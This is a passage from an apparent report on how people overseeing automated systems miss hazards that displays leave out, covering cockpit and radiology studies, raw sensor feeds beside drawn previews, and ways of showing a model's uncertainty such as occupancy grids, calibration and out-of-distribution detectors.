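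Part of the gap may come from differences between the two groups of readers. The researchers had not originally planned the second group, so they could not assign readers at random. Readers with the software also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers, which suggests that they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. That difference was not statistically significant, and at nine percentage points it was much smaller than the difference for unmarked cancers.

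Readers probably gave blank films so much weight because such films were unusual. In an earlier evaluation, the software had placed about two marks on each case, and most of them were false. Readers learned that a mark meant little, so the absence of marks began to look informative. False alarms can therefore make people trust an aid more when it marks nothing, even as they trust its marks less.

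All the readers who used the software had taken part in an earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases had one or two unmarked cancers and six to 11 unmarked healthy cases. In that trial, between 8% and 25% of the unmarked cases in a set were cancers. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, or 33%. Only ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire about the change, and four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five found its marks more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting.

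Alberdi and colleagues suggest that an unmarked film could lead a reader to search it less thoroughly, or to notice something suspicious and then dismiss it because the software had not marked it. Telling people to look for themselves first should help with the shortened search, but it would help less when they notice something and later dismiss it. These readers had also already been told to study the films in the usual way before turning to the marks.

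Readers also made better decisions about healthy women when the films were blank. In real screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, the reassurance of a blank film is nearly always correct. The earlier trial, with 50 readers and 180 cases, found no significant effect of the software on average accuracy.

### What pilots miss outside the window

Pilots have a large window and, increasingly, displays that compete with it for their attention. A head-up display is a transparent screen that shows flight data over the outside view. A "highway in the sky" is a drawn flight path, usually a tunnel of boxes on the instrument panel, that the pilot steers through. It previews the plan live, much as the blue line on the tablet does.

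Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, pooled 26 studies in which pilots met an unexpected event, nearly always in a simulator. The events included warning lights and aircraft on the runway, and each was clearly visible to anyone looking at the right place. The pilots, who had received no training about the event and no hint that it was coming, missed 32% of the events.

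The team calculated the rates by adding up the misses and the events across studies, so larger studies counted for more. The table combines their figures with those in the journal version of the review, *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009).

| Events | Missed with the display | Missed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Head-up display, events outside the window | 36% | 27% |
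| Head-up display, first surprising event anywhere | 37% | 48% |
| Drawn path, events outside the window | 45% | 22% |
| Drawn path, first surprising event outside the window | 55% | 33% |

The evidence against head-up displays is mixed. Pilots using one missed more events outside, but they did no worse on the first event that took them completely by surprise, where a difference in their favour was not statistically significant. Wickens and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven, because some of the studies without a head-up display gave pilots a path drawn on the panel, which pulls their eyes down.

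The result for the drawn path is more consistent. Pilots following a drawn path missed about twice as many outside events, and the gap remained for the first surprise. *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management* (Wickens, 2005) discusses the general problem of attention getting stuck on one display or task, and lists compelling 3D displays and complacency about automation among its causes.

To explain the misses, Wickens and colleagues used a computer model of where pilots look. The simulated eye moves around the cockpit twice a second, tending toward places that stand out, change often or matter to the task, and avoiding long movements. An event that the eye hasn't reached within 7.5 seconds counts as a miss. The team represented a complete surprise by setting the expected rate of change at the event's location to zero, so little drew the eye there. The model's predictions correlated at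 0.73 with the measured miss rates across six conditions. The model predicts that a single pilot who must keep clear of other aircraft by watching a traffic display would miss 52% of surprising events outside, and 83% if the pilot also had to deal with an engine failure. No experiment has measured those two rates, and the 7.5-second limit is the value that fitted earlier data best.

Four of the studies in the review come close to testing a plan preview directly. Pilots received a faulty instruction from air traffic control, and some saw the cleared route drawn on a map or similar display. They missed 64% of the errors with the drawing and 65% without it. The drawing seemed to help with instructions that were possible but unwise, such as a turn onto an occupied taxiway, where misses fell from 86% to 75%. It made no reliable difference for plainly impossible instructions.

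### When the drawn path helped

One experiment gave contrary evidence. Iani and Wickens, in *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*, had 40 pilots fly three simulated landings, half following a tunnel drawn on the display and half following written heading and altitude commands. On the third landing, a storm unexpectedly changed direction shortly before the pilots had to choose between a short approach and a longer detour.

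Afterwards, 60% of the pilots with the tunnel said they had noticed the storm change course, compared with 20% of those without it. Pilots with the tunnel also stayed closer to the intended path, deviating by an average of 15 metres instead of 203. Iani and Wickens think that the tunnel made flying easier and left the pilots more attention for the weather.

However, the storm appeared on a map inside the cockpit, and checking the weather was part of the pilots' job. In the earlier studies where pilots with a drawn path did worse, the event was visible only through the window and the pilots had little reason to expect it. A good preview may free attention that people then direct mostly to the displays, which would explain both results.

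The experiment was also small, with five pilots in each combination of conditions, and it relied on what pilots remembered noticing. The two groups made similar choices. About 55% of pilots with the tunnel stayed on the shorter approach, compared with 65% of those without it, although the storm posed little danger to that route in half of the flights.

### Looking at the hazard without acting

A driver or pilot who watches the world instead of the display can still miss an obstacle. Kennedy (2021), in *Predicting Inattentional Blindness with Pupillary Response in a Simulated Flight Task*, analysed data from a NASA laboratory experiment in which 60 people landed a simulated aircraft while a truck sat on the runway ahead. Twelve of the 20 people who only monitored a fully automated landing missed the truck, as did eight of the 20 who flew entirely by hand and four of the 20 who shared the work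 with the automation.

Only the difference between full and partial automation was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that monitoring is worse than flying by hand. It does suggest that doing some of the work keeps people more alert than doing all or none of it. People with wider pupils, a sign of mental effort, were more likely to notice the truck. Earlier research that Kennedy reviews found that people who miss an unexpected object may have looked at it for as long as people who notice it.

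In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues found a different failure on a test track. Drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for about 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the automation did not avoid. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

The drivers had received instructions about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act, because they expected the car to deal with it. Half an hour without a mistake was enough to create that expectation. A driver who looks up from an empty screen and sees a bag in the lane may therefore still wait for the car to respond.

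### Instructions, reminders and test hazards

Skitka tried several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. One group's ordinary training mentioned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges. A second group learned that they had to check them. A third learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid both. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

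Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and neither training, the prompt nor a partner made a significant difference to these errors of omission. Learning about the two kinds of error did reduce errors of commission, from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six.

The "Verify" prompt could not help when the aid was silent, because it appeared only with the aid's messages. An instruction to check every message has the same weakness. The only training that addressed silence told students to keep watching the gauges when nothing prompted them, and it still failed. Partners might have helped more if each co-pilot had not also been working through multiplication problems.

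Holding people accountable for their performance has a similarly modest record. In a study of airline-style cockpits with computer displays, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that imposing accountability on pilots made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable on their own checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may only describe careful pilots without showing how to make others careful. Pilots also tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there, so a reviewer's later recollection that the lane was clear may be unreliable.

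Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the word "over-reliance" encourages the wrong remedies because it implies a bad attitude that training or a new procedure could correct, while some of the causes lie elsewhere. For example, a radiologist may have learned to find unmarked films reassuring by seeing thousands that were healthy.

Experiencing a failure seems to help more than having one described. In the pooled cockpit studies, pilots missed 48% of first events and 29% of later ones. The rate fell from 50% to 23% for events outside the window but did not fall for events inside the cockpit. Part of the drop may be because more of the studies of first events used a drawn path. Even so, it is the largest improvement in any of these results that came without changing the equipment.

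Deliberate test hazards aim to produce the same effect. Airport security already uses them, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The screener finds out afterwards whether a missed item was a test. If a supervisor of automated cars inserted one test in every 500 clear pictures, a reviewer would meet an unannounced hazard about 40 times as often as in the road example, where the rate is about one in 20,000.

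The tests would also measure the reviewer's performance. A company that relied on real misses would need two million clear pictures to collect 100 cases, and would learn of those misses through accidents. With test hazards, it would need 50,000 pictures.

An extra obstacle drawn on the tablet as a test would teach the receptionist to study the tablet. To prepare her for a hazard the system doesn't represent, the test has to put the obstacle in the room or in a camera picture and leave it off the floor plan. For drivers, this is practical in a simulator or on a closed course, but hardly on a public road.

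### From the laboratory to the car and the control desk

Hazards are far more common in laboratory studies than in real work. Skitka's students met an unannounced event about every 11 minutes, and half of the mammograms in Alberdi's set showed cancer. The cockpit results suggest that people miss more hazards when they expect fewer, so in this respect the experiments probably understate the problem.

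Other differences could make these studies overstate how much people miss. The students were earning course credit and were in no danger when a gauge entered the red zone, while a driver could crash. Many of the pooled cockpit studies used a single pilot, and Hooey and colleagues expect two pilots to miss less, although the pairs in Skitka's study did not. Alberdi and colleagues also cite a study in which mammographers' accuracy in tests had little relation to their accuracy in the clinic.

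Accident records can't easily show how often pilots miss events. Wickens and colleagues hoped to include them in their review but found that in nearly all the relevant accidents the pilots had eventually noticed the event, so they could not get a miss rate from the records. The records do contain examples of missed failures, though. Before a mid-air collision over Brazil in 2006, one crew did not notice that their aircraft's position broadcast had stopped working. Collision-avoidance equipment depends on these broadcasts, so neither crew received a warning.

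The direction of the effect is fairly certain, because students, film readers and pilots all missed more when a display showed nothing or drew their attention elsewhere. The size of the effect is uncertain, and a 41% miss rate on a desktop flight task can't be used to estimate how often drivers will trust a lane that a display shows as empty. In the IIHS study, which tested car displays directly, most people struggled to interpret a missing vehicle icon.

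Checking a plan from a desk can take more effort than the checks in these experiments. Skitka's students could check the aid by glancing at the gauges, and the pilots only had to look up. Someone overseeing a delivery fleet, or an AI system that plans over days, may have to request a camera recording, read logs or telephone someone on the site. None of the experiments measured how often people make a check that takes ten minutes, but people who skip a one-second check 41% of the time are unlikely to do better when the check takes longer and the preview already looks complete.

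## Putting raw sensor data beside the drawn scene

Checking a plan takes less effort when the evidence is already on the screen. The delivery robot's tablet could show the robot's camera picture next to the floor plan, so that the receptionist could compare the two before pressing "go". The camera picture is a raw sensor feed, meaning sensor output shown to the reviewer before the system has interpreted it.

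### How a feed bypasses the model

Without a feed, the preview $v$ depends on the world only through the model $m$ and the plan $\pi$. A feed gives the drawing software the sensor readings as a third input:

$$v = h(m, \pi, \sigma(s))$$

The office with the flat floor and the office with the step still produce the same map and the same blue line, but their camera images differ, so the two screens differ too. The data-processing inequality now limits what the receptionist can learn to $I(s;\sigma(s))$, everything the sensors recorded about the office, which is higher than the previous limit of $I(s;m)$, the part that the labelling software kept. If two offices gave identical sensor readings, the feed would not help the receptionist tell them apart.

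Even with the higher limit, she may not notice the step. The vertical face of a step down is not visible from the upper floor. If the robot's camera is one metre above the floor and four metres from the edge, the edge hides the first 40 centimetres of the lower floor, and the picture shows only a line where the carpet pattern jumps. A metal strip along the edge would make the step much easier to spot.

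Other errors in the robot's map would be easier to see on camera. The box of printer paper would be recognizable, and nobody would mistake a colleague sitting on the floor for a desk. A few seconds of video would show that another colleague is walking towards the strip, though a still photograph would not. The power cable would cover only a few dozen pixels, but the receptionist could predict what would happen if a wheel caught it, which the model leaves out.

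Even with the video, the fire door would still surprise the reviewer. The video correctly shows that the door is open, but the robot is wrong about what the door will do in half a minute. A video feed can correct the model's description of the present, but the reviewer has to work out the future from it.

### A drawn runway and a sensed one

Pilots use both drawn scenes and live sensor images, and US rules treat them very differently. The US aviation regulator's guidance, *Airworthiness Approval of Enhanced Vision System, Enhanced Flight Vision System* (FAA, 2025), distinguishes synthetic from enhanced vision systems. A synthetic vision system draws the terrain as it would look from the flight deck, using a stored database and the aircraft's position, altitude and attitude. An enhanced vision system displays a live image from a sensor, such as an infrared camera or a millimetre-wave radar.

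Synthetic vision lets a pilot in thick cloud see a mountain, which helps prevent one of the main causes of fatal accidents, flying a working aircraft into the ground. But it shows only what is in its data. Kramer, Prinzel and colleagues (2005) note in *Advanced Pathway Guidance Evaluations on a Synthetic Vision Head-Up Display* that NASA's version draws nothing above the terrain, so the pilot sees a "clear sky" where an enhanced system would show the sensor's image of the sky. A crane put up after the last database update would also be missing.

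Other aircraft can appear in a synthetic scene only if the system receives data about them, and even then it may leave some out. Garmin (2026), which makes such displays, warns pilots that aircraft within 500 feet of the ground may not appear in the synthetic picture, or may appear only as a partial symbol. The picture also omits aircraft whose altitude is unknown and any aircraft within 250 feet to either side. Pilots close to the ground or to another aircraft therefore have particular reason not to assume the air around them is clear when the picture shows no traffic.

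The rules differ most during a landing in poor visibility. The pilot follows instruments down to a published minimum height, often about 200 feet, and may continue only if the runway or its lights are visible. Until 2004, the pilot had to see them with the naked eye, according to the FAA's *Enhanced Flight Vision System Operations* (2022). A pilot with approved equipment and training may now use the live sensor image instead. One version of the procedure allows this down to 100 feet above the landing area, where the pilot must also see the runway with natural vision. The other, which the FAA added in a 2016 rule, allows it all the way to the ground.

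The FAA's *Section 4. Arrival Procedures*, part of its manual for pilots, states that a pilot may not use a drawn, or synthetic, image in place of natural vision to descend below the minimum, whatever display it appears on. It also states that a synthetic system does not provide a real-time sensor image of the outside scene.

To use the live image, the pilot must judge how far the sensor lets them see, confirm that this meets the visibility the approach requires, and identify the lights or runway markings in the image. The pilot cannot do this if fog is thick enough to block the sensor. With a drawn runway, the pilot could pass the same test in any weather, because the software draws it equally sharply in clear air and in fog. The invented road display had the same fault, since its picture looked just as clear when the risk was 12 times as high.

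If the live image or the symbols fail before touchdown, the pilot should climb away and try again, unless continuing is safer. In the version that goes all the way to the ground, the second pilot has a separate display of the sensor image and can intervene. The image must also appear on a head-up display or an equivalent, so that the pilot keeps looking along the flight path. A sensor image on the instrument panel may help the pilot understand the surroundings, but it doesn't qualify.

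An earlier FAA circular, since replaced, covered equipment that combines precise guidance with synthetic vision, a drawn picture of the scene. It did so only for specially authorized approaches that use a ground-based landing beam. The FAA was not then authorizing such equipment for descents below 200 feet on satellite-guided approaches. Pilots may also combine a drawn scene with a live sensor image, as long as the drawn part does not interfere with their view of that image or the real runway.

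These rules affect what manufacturers build. In *Operational and Human Factors Considerations for Synthetic Vision Systems and Head-worn Displays*, Fercho, Watson and colleagues (2026) found at least four makers of head-worn displays for civil aircraft. Three combined synthetic vision with a sensor image, and none offered synthetic vision alone. Responses to the team's survey of 70 specialists suggested that companies could more easily justify investing in systems with a live sensor, because existing rules already give those systems a use in landing.

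### Four layouts

The layouts below combine a feed with a preview and differ in how much work they leave to the reviewer.

The tablet shows the floor plan on one half and the robot's camera feed on the other. The video has no marks on it, so nothing in it looks more important than the box of paper. But the receptionist has to match a plan seen from above with video shot from the robot's height. The designer could make this easier by drawing the robot's map from the camera's position, so that the two views line up and an object missing from the map stands out.

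The software can draw the blue line and the outlines of known objects directly on the live video. If the line runs through a box that has no outline, the receptionist can see the mismatch without comparing two pictures. This layout can also expose an error in the robot's estimate of its own position. If the robot is 40 centimetres from its position on the map, the mark for the top stair will appear about 40 centimetres from the real stair.

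Aviation's live landing displays use this layout. The FAA requires that symbols such as the flight path marker line up with the outside view and that the display not obscure it. According to its guidance, symbols light up only a small fraction of the screen, leaving the rest clear.

When video is available on demand, the receptionist sees only the floor plan until she presses a button. This saves her attention, but she can't tell from the preview when to press it. If she opens the video for one in ten of the plans that look clear, she will on average open it for only one in ten of those that hide a hazard. She can do better only with outside knowledge, for example that the cleaners have just been in or that the route is new.

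**Unexplained returns only.** The software compares each sensor reading with the reading it would expect from its map, and shows only those that don't match. For a lidar pulse with measured distance $r_i$ and expected distance $\hat{r}_i$, it draws a dot when

$$|r_i - \hat{r}_i| > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a tolerance. Most of the time the screen is nearly empty, and any dots deserve a look. This layout would suit the motorcycle that the confidence threshold removed from the screen in fog. The sensor readings would still be there, with no tracked object to account for them.

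This layout's weakness is that software decides what counts as explained. In Tempe, the system tracked the pedestrian until the impact under a series of wrong labels. Because it had assigned her lidar returns to a known object, a display of unexplained returns would probably have left her out. Such a display would also miss the step and the box of paper in the office, since the pulses pass above both and return from the far wall at the expected distance.

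Raw sensor data is also noisy. If a lidar sends 1,000 pulses a sweep, ten sweeps a second, and 1% of them give stray readings, the screen shows 100 false dots every second. The designer would then have to hide dots that don't last or don't form a cluster, which brings back the confidence thresholds and persistence filters that hid the motorcycle.

NASA planned a related check for synthetic vision. Kramer and colleagues describe sensors that would check the terrain database for errors and detect objects missing from it, although the pilot would still see a picture that was mostly drawn.

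| Layout | Box of paper on the route | Colleague labelled "desk" | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed beside the scene | In the video, missing from the plan | Visible as a person | Matching two pictures takes time |
| Marks over live video | The blue line runs through it | A person inside a "desk" outline | Marks compete with unmarked objects |
| Feed on demand | Visible if she opens the video | Visible if she opens the video | The preview gives no reason to open it |
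| Unexplained lidar returns | Missing, because the pulses pass over it | Missing, because the "desk" accounts for her | Software decides what to show |

### Marks that attract attention and marks that divert it

Marks over live video look like the best compromise in the table, and researchers have tested something similar on windscreens. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025) cites two studies of inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view because attention is elsewhere. In both, drivers were less likely to miss a potential hazard, such as a pedestrian or a braking car, when the windscreen display drew a box around it.

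Other results are less encouraging. In *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested highlighted hazards with 20 people in a driving simulator. They found that the effect on drivers' awareness depended on the amount of traffic and the type and location of the object. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* cites a study in which drivers using a windscreen overlay were less likely to see pedestrians crossing the road.

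These findings can be reconciled if marking an object helps people see it but makes them less likely to see everything else. Yeh's (2000) dissertation on military displays, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, directly supports this. It found that marks helped people find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. A hazard missing from the system's model is like an unexpected target, because the software can't mark it.

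Yeh also found that people noticed more unexpected targets near a marked object when the marks were only partly reliable. In a related experiment, *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), 16 military personnel flew an unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets, with marks that were right either 100% or 75% of the time. If Yeh's result holds for driving, improving the software until its boxes are nearly always right could make drivers worse at noticing what it still misses.

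*Monocular Presentation Attenuates Change Blindness During the Use of Augmented Reality* describes a study of surgical training in which people missed critical events more often when the display laid extra information over the image of the body. In all five experiments in *Through the Google Glass* (Lewis and Neider, 2016), a single word on a head-up display disrupted people's search for a target, even when they had instructions to ignore it.

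The position of the marks may matter more than their number. Kramer and colleagues describe an experiment by Snow and French in which a drawn flight path and runway outline, lined up with the real scene, helped pilots notice events close to the symbols or directly behind them. A box of paper on the robot's route would be close to the blue line or behind it, and the line draws the eye to the strip of floor where an obstacle matters most. This is a reason to overlay the planned path on the video and leave out most of the outlines around objects the robot already avoids. The path would help less with a hazard that approaches from the side, as the pedestrian in Tempe did.

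The designer can also remove the drawn layer when the real view matters most. In a simulator test reported in *Pathway design effects on synthetic vision head-up displays*, Kramer, Prinzel and colleagues had nine pilots each fly 15 landings with a synthetic scene on the head-up display. The aircraft came out of the cloud at about 500 feet, and by 200 feet the system had removed the drawn terrain and the flight path. On one landing, another airliner had moved onto the runway, and the team had switched off the systems that would have warned of it. Eight pilots noticed the airliner. The researchers counted the ninth as a miss, but he said afterwards that he had seen it, thought it was too late to go around, and decided to land beyond it.

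That is a better result than the pooled cockpit studies found for drawn paths. But the experiment had no group that landed without the synthetic scene, and the briefing stressed that pilots must watch for traffic. Drivers may also differ from pilots. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* points out that a pilot mostly looks at cloud and open sky, while a driver faces fast-moving, conspicuous objects that can kill.

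### Conditions that blind the feed as well

A car's screen and its video usually rely on the same cameras, so fog, glare and darkness impair both. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the road model misses 50 hazards in clear air and 600 in fog, and that video would reveal four out of five of the missed hazards in clear air but only one in ten in fog. A reviewer who checked every picture carefully would still miss 10 hazards in clear air and 540 in fog. If fog did not affect the video, the reviewer would miss 120 in fog.

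Raw video at least shows fog. A remote operator who sees a grey picture knows that the risk has risen, which was reason enough to stop in the earlier arithmetic. The same is true when a camera faces the sun. In the Tesla crashes that NHTSA is investigating, a washed-out camera picture might have shown drivers that the system's view was obscured, whether or not its own alert worked.

Some sensor failures leave no sign in the image. The FAA warns pilots that infrared systems cannot sense the LED lights that airports are installing in place of older, hotter bulbs. An approach with LED lights can look normal in infrared except that the lights are missing, so the FAA notes the problem in the published remarks for each airport that has them. Infrared can also lose a contrast between two colours that the naked eye would see easily, and the brightness and sensitivity settings can change what is visible.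 Even a "raw" image therefore depends on choices somebody made about the equipment.

In darkness, a camera may be the wrong sensor to show. In the Tempe video, the pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, although the lidar had detected her more than three seconds before that. A display of raw lidar points would probably have shown a cluster moving across the road. But few people can read a point cloud easily, and participants in the PerceptTwin tests judged some plans less accurately from a point cloud than from a simulated room.

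On the invented road in clear air, only about one clear preview in 20,000 misses a hazard. If comparing each preview with the video takes eight seconds, a reviewer would spend about 44 hours on comparisons for each hidden hazard, and few people could stay alert through that many matching pictures. In fog, the comparisons would take under four hours per hidden hazard, but the video would rarely show it.

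People can look at the right place and still miss what is there, as the test-track drivers did. In *Change blindness in simulated driving in individuals with homonymous visual field loss*, drivers with normal vision looked at the pedestrian every time but missed some changes in the scene. *The Commingled Division of Visual Attention* argues that graphics on a windscreen could make such misses more likely, and that laboratory tests probably understate the problem because participants know they will have to report what they saw.

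A feed also shows only what the sensor can see at the time of the review. From the office door, the robot's camera cannot see the floor behind the desks, and a ship's radar in Bermuda cannot show a shoal off Nantucket. If a plan will run for several days, the reviewer has no sensor data to compare with the drawing for most of the plan, because the sensors cannot yet observe the places and events it will reach.

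## Asking the model to show its own doubts

The robot's camera cannot see the floor behind the desks, but its software can record that this area is unmeasured. If the preview marks the area as unmeasured, the receptionist can see which parts of the plan depend on a guess. Engineers can also have the system estimate how likely each part of its prediction is to be wrong and show that estimate in the preview.

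### Free, occupied and unknown

Each cell of the delivery robot's grid stores the probability that it is occupied. *Unknown area exploration for robots with energy constraints* (2022) describes the usual procedure, in which every cell starts at 50% and sensor readings raise or lower that probability. Suppose each laser pulse that passes through a cell divides the odds of an obstacle there by four. One pulse lowers the probability from 50% to 20%, two lower it to about 6%, and three to about 1.5%.

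The software then turns this number into a colour, commonly white for explored floor, grey for unknown and black for obstacles. The simplest rule in *Occupancy Grids* (2013) labels a cell occupied above 50%, empty below 50% and unknown at exactly 50%. Under this rule, one stray pulse can turn a grey cell white, so the paper also suggests treating a range of values as unknown.

Path-planning software often needs only a label for each cell, drivable or non-drivable. *Self-Assessment of Evidential Grid Map Fusion for Robust Motion Planning* (2024) describes assigning these labels with a single threshold. At a threshold of 60%, every unmeasured cell counts as drivable, and at 40% none does. A tablet that draws the 60% version shows unmeasured floor in the same white as measured floor, so the picture looks complete even though it would omit a person kneeling on the unmeasured part. According to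 *Is it Worth to Reason about Uncertainty in Occupancy Grid Maps* (2022), planners traditionally assume that all unknown cells are free.

*An Open-Source System for Vision-Based Micro-Aerial Vehicle Mapping, Planning, and Flight* (Oleynikova, Lanegger and colleagues, 2018) describes a drone for inspecting earthquake-damaged buildings. According to the paper, the assumption that unobserved space is free is excellent where obstacles are sparse or the sensors cover most of the surroundings, but unsafe for a drone with a narrow view flying close to rubble. The drone's planner crosses only space that the sensors have confirmed to be free, which makes it harder to reach a goal the drone has not yet seen. During flight, the software also rechecks routes planned on a stored map, because something may have moved since the drone made the map.

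Grey cells would not reveal the step by the windows, because the software counts that floor as measured. Each sweep would divide the odds of an obstacle by four, so ten sweeps would reduce them to about one in a million. The calculation treats the sweeps as independent evidence, but they all share the same blind region, so the tenth adds nothing to what the first showed about the floor. *Confidence-aware Occupancy Grid Mapping* (Agha-mohammadi, 2016) argues more generally that the confidence values in these grids often do not match their real error.

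### Floor hidden behind a photocopier

Objects also hide whatever is behind them. A photocopier 60 centimetres wide, standing two metres from the robot, hides a strip 1.8 metres wide at six metres. The hidden area between those distances is 4.8 square metres, or 1,920 cells.

If the tablet draws the wedge in white, the blue line seems to pass through open floor. Drawing it in grey shows the receptionist that the line runs along the edge of a space where someone might be kneeling, so she can look before pressing "go". Because the wedge changes as the robot moves, a preview that she approves at the door should mark both the floor hidden from the door and the corners where the robot will come close to floor it has not yet seen.

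### Confidence scores and calibration

A detector's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that 80% of the objects with a score of 0.8 are correct. To measure the mismatch, researchers sort the predictions into groups with similar scores and calculate the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left|\,\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\right|$$

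Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in group $b$, $N$ is the total, $\text{conf}_b$ is the group's average score and $\text{acc}_b$ is the share that are correct. Suppose 800 of 1,000 detections have an average score of 0.9 and 85% of them are correct, while the other 200 average 0.6 and half are correct. The error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.06.

Engineers can train for calibration with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the prediction was right, 0 if not). If a detector is right 70% of the time, a predicted probability of 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21, while an overconfident 0.95 gives 0.27.

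A preview could draw low-scoring objects as faint outlines. The car's screen would then show the motorcycle in fog, along with many shadows. But a detector scores only the objects it reports, so the preview still couldn't show a pedestrian the detector missed altogether.

Calibration also describes an average. Suppose the car from the invented road figures drives half its stretches in clear air and half in fog, and its software attaches the same risk, 1 in 3,075, to every clear picture. That figure is right on average, but it is about six times too high in clear air and about half the true risk in fog. To do better, the software has to detect the fog, and Tesla's software failed to detect poor visibility in several of the crashes NHTSA investigated.

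### Disagreement between models

Another method trains several models on the same task, each from a different random starting point or on a different sample of the data. The models tend to agree on situations that are common in the training data and to diverge on rare ones. All of them receive the same sensor readings and planned action, and the software measures how far their predictions spread:

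$$u = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\hat{f}_k - \bar{f}\right)^2$$

where $\hat{f}_k$ is the prediction of model $k$, $\bar{f}$ is the average and $K$ is the number of models. Suppose five models predict how far a cup will slide when a robot arm nudges it. If they predict 10, 10, 11, 9 and 10 centimetres, the spread is 0.4. If they predict 2, 14, 0, 10 and 9, it is 27.2. A preview could draw five transparent cups, which would form a tight cluster in one case and a scatter in the other. Planners can use the same figure to avoid uncertain plans.

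Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* that this method is impractical for video models, which typically have billions of parameters, because it requires running several models or running one many times. Agreement can also be misleading. If none of the training videos shows a wheel catching a cable, all five models may predict that the cable will lie still, and the spread will be close to zero.

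### Detectors of unfamiliar input

A detector of unfamiliar input compares the current image with the system's training images. One common version measures the distance between the internal features that an object detector computes for the new image and those of the fifth-closest training image. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the software flags the image, and the tablet could then draw a coloured border around the whole floor plan.

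Other versions score each pixel, so the preview could tint just the unfamiliar patch. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tests one on road scenes containing animals, unusual vehicles, boxes and debris. The detector learns from ordinary street pictures with objects from another image collection pasted in at random. Researchers usually measure the share of ordinary pixels that such a detector wrongly flags when set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Even a 1% rate would wrongly flag about 20,000 pixels in a picture of two million.

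Software can miss something in an image that looks ordinary. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested this in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* with YOLOv8, a widely used object detector that found 64.3% of the people in a set of everyday photographs. They used several monitors, each allowed a false-alarm rate of 5%, to reject images in which YOLOv8 had probably missed someone. They then measured the share of people YOLOv8 had found in the images that passed.

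Three detectors of unfamiliar input raised that share to only 65.1–65.5%. They scored 52.5 to 54.3 at separating safe images from unsafe ones, where guessing scores 50. They were more useful on pictures that really were unusual, such as sketches and handmade toys.

The team's own monitor raised the share to 84.5%. Trained on examples of YOLOv8's misses, it compared YOLOv8's internal features with those of a second, general-purpose vision model. In rain, snow and fog the improvement was smaller, from 66.1% to 71.4%. Even in the everyday photographs that passed, YOLOv8 had missed about 15% of the people. The monitor also judges the whole image, so a reviewer would learn that YOLOv8 might have missed someone but not where to look.

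### Video predictions with the doubtful parts in red

Mei and colleagues at Princeton built a video world model that shows which parts of its predictions are uncertain. A small added network uses the model's internal features and the robot's planned movement to estimate the probability that each small part of the video is accurate within a chosen tolerance. The team trained this network with the Brier score and similar measures, and displayed its output as a heat map with the most uncertain areas in red.

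The red areas of the heat map often made sense. In one video the model generated a nonexistent green object inside the robot's gripper, and in another a carrot appeared from nowhere. The heat map marked both, along with the part of the scene hidden by the robot's arm as it picked up a spoon.

Over the whole test set, confidence matched error much less closely. The team built three versions and measured the correlation between confidence and actual error, where −1 would mean that confidence always fell as error rose. Two versions scored −0.373 and −0.172. The third had a positive correlation until the researchers excluded the range of large errors, which had few training examples, and then it scored −0.130. All three versions had low calibration errors, which is compatible with weak correlation. A network that gave every patch the same average confidence would be well calibrated but would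 not show a reviewer which patch was wrong.

The team also ran 50 trials with a real robot arm in unfamiliar conditions, including new background objects, different lighting and a towel attached to the gripper. The heat maps marked faulty areas in these trials too. But the mathematical guarantee of calibration holds only for situations like those in the training data, and the model has a short memory, so it may lose track of a doubtful area as a video continues.

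### What drivers do with a display of doubt

Researchers have tested displays of uncertainty in driving simulators. *Automation Transparency*, by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 34 people rode in an automated car on a simulated motorway while doing a visual search task on a tablet. For half of them, the instrument panel also showed a stylized heartbeat that rose from 50 to 140 beats a minute as fog thickened. At the end, in the thickest fog, the car asked the participants to take control seven seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle.

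Both groups could see the fog, but only those with the heartbeat adjusted their behaviour to it. As visibility fell, they trusted the car less, looked at the road more and did less of the search task. In the emergency, their minimum time to collision averaged 2.77 seconds, against 1.64 seconds for the others, and they steered less abruptly. They did not take over significantly faster, and they reported more effort, partly because they had to keep checking the display.

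The heartbeat followed the fog exactly, so it was never wrong. The experiment did not test what drivers would do if a hazard appeared in clear weather while the heartbeat stayed calm. They might well have taken the calm heartbeat as a sign that the road was safe, as people do with an empty lane on a screen.

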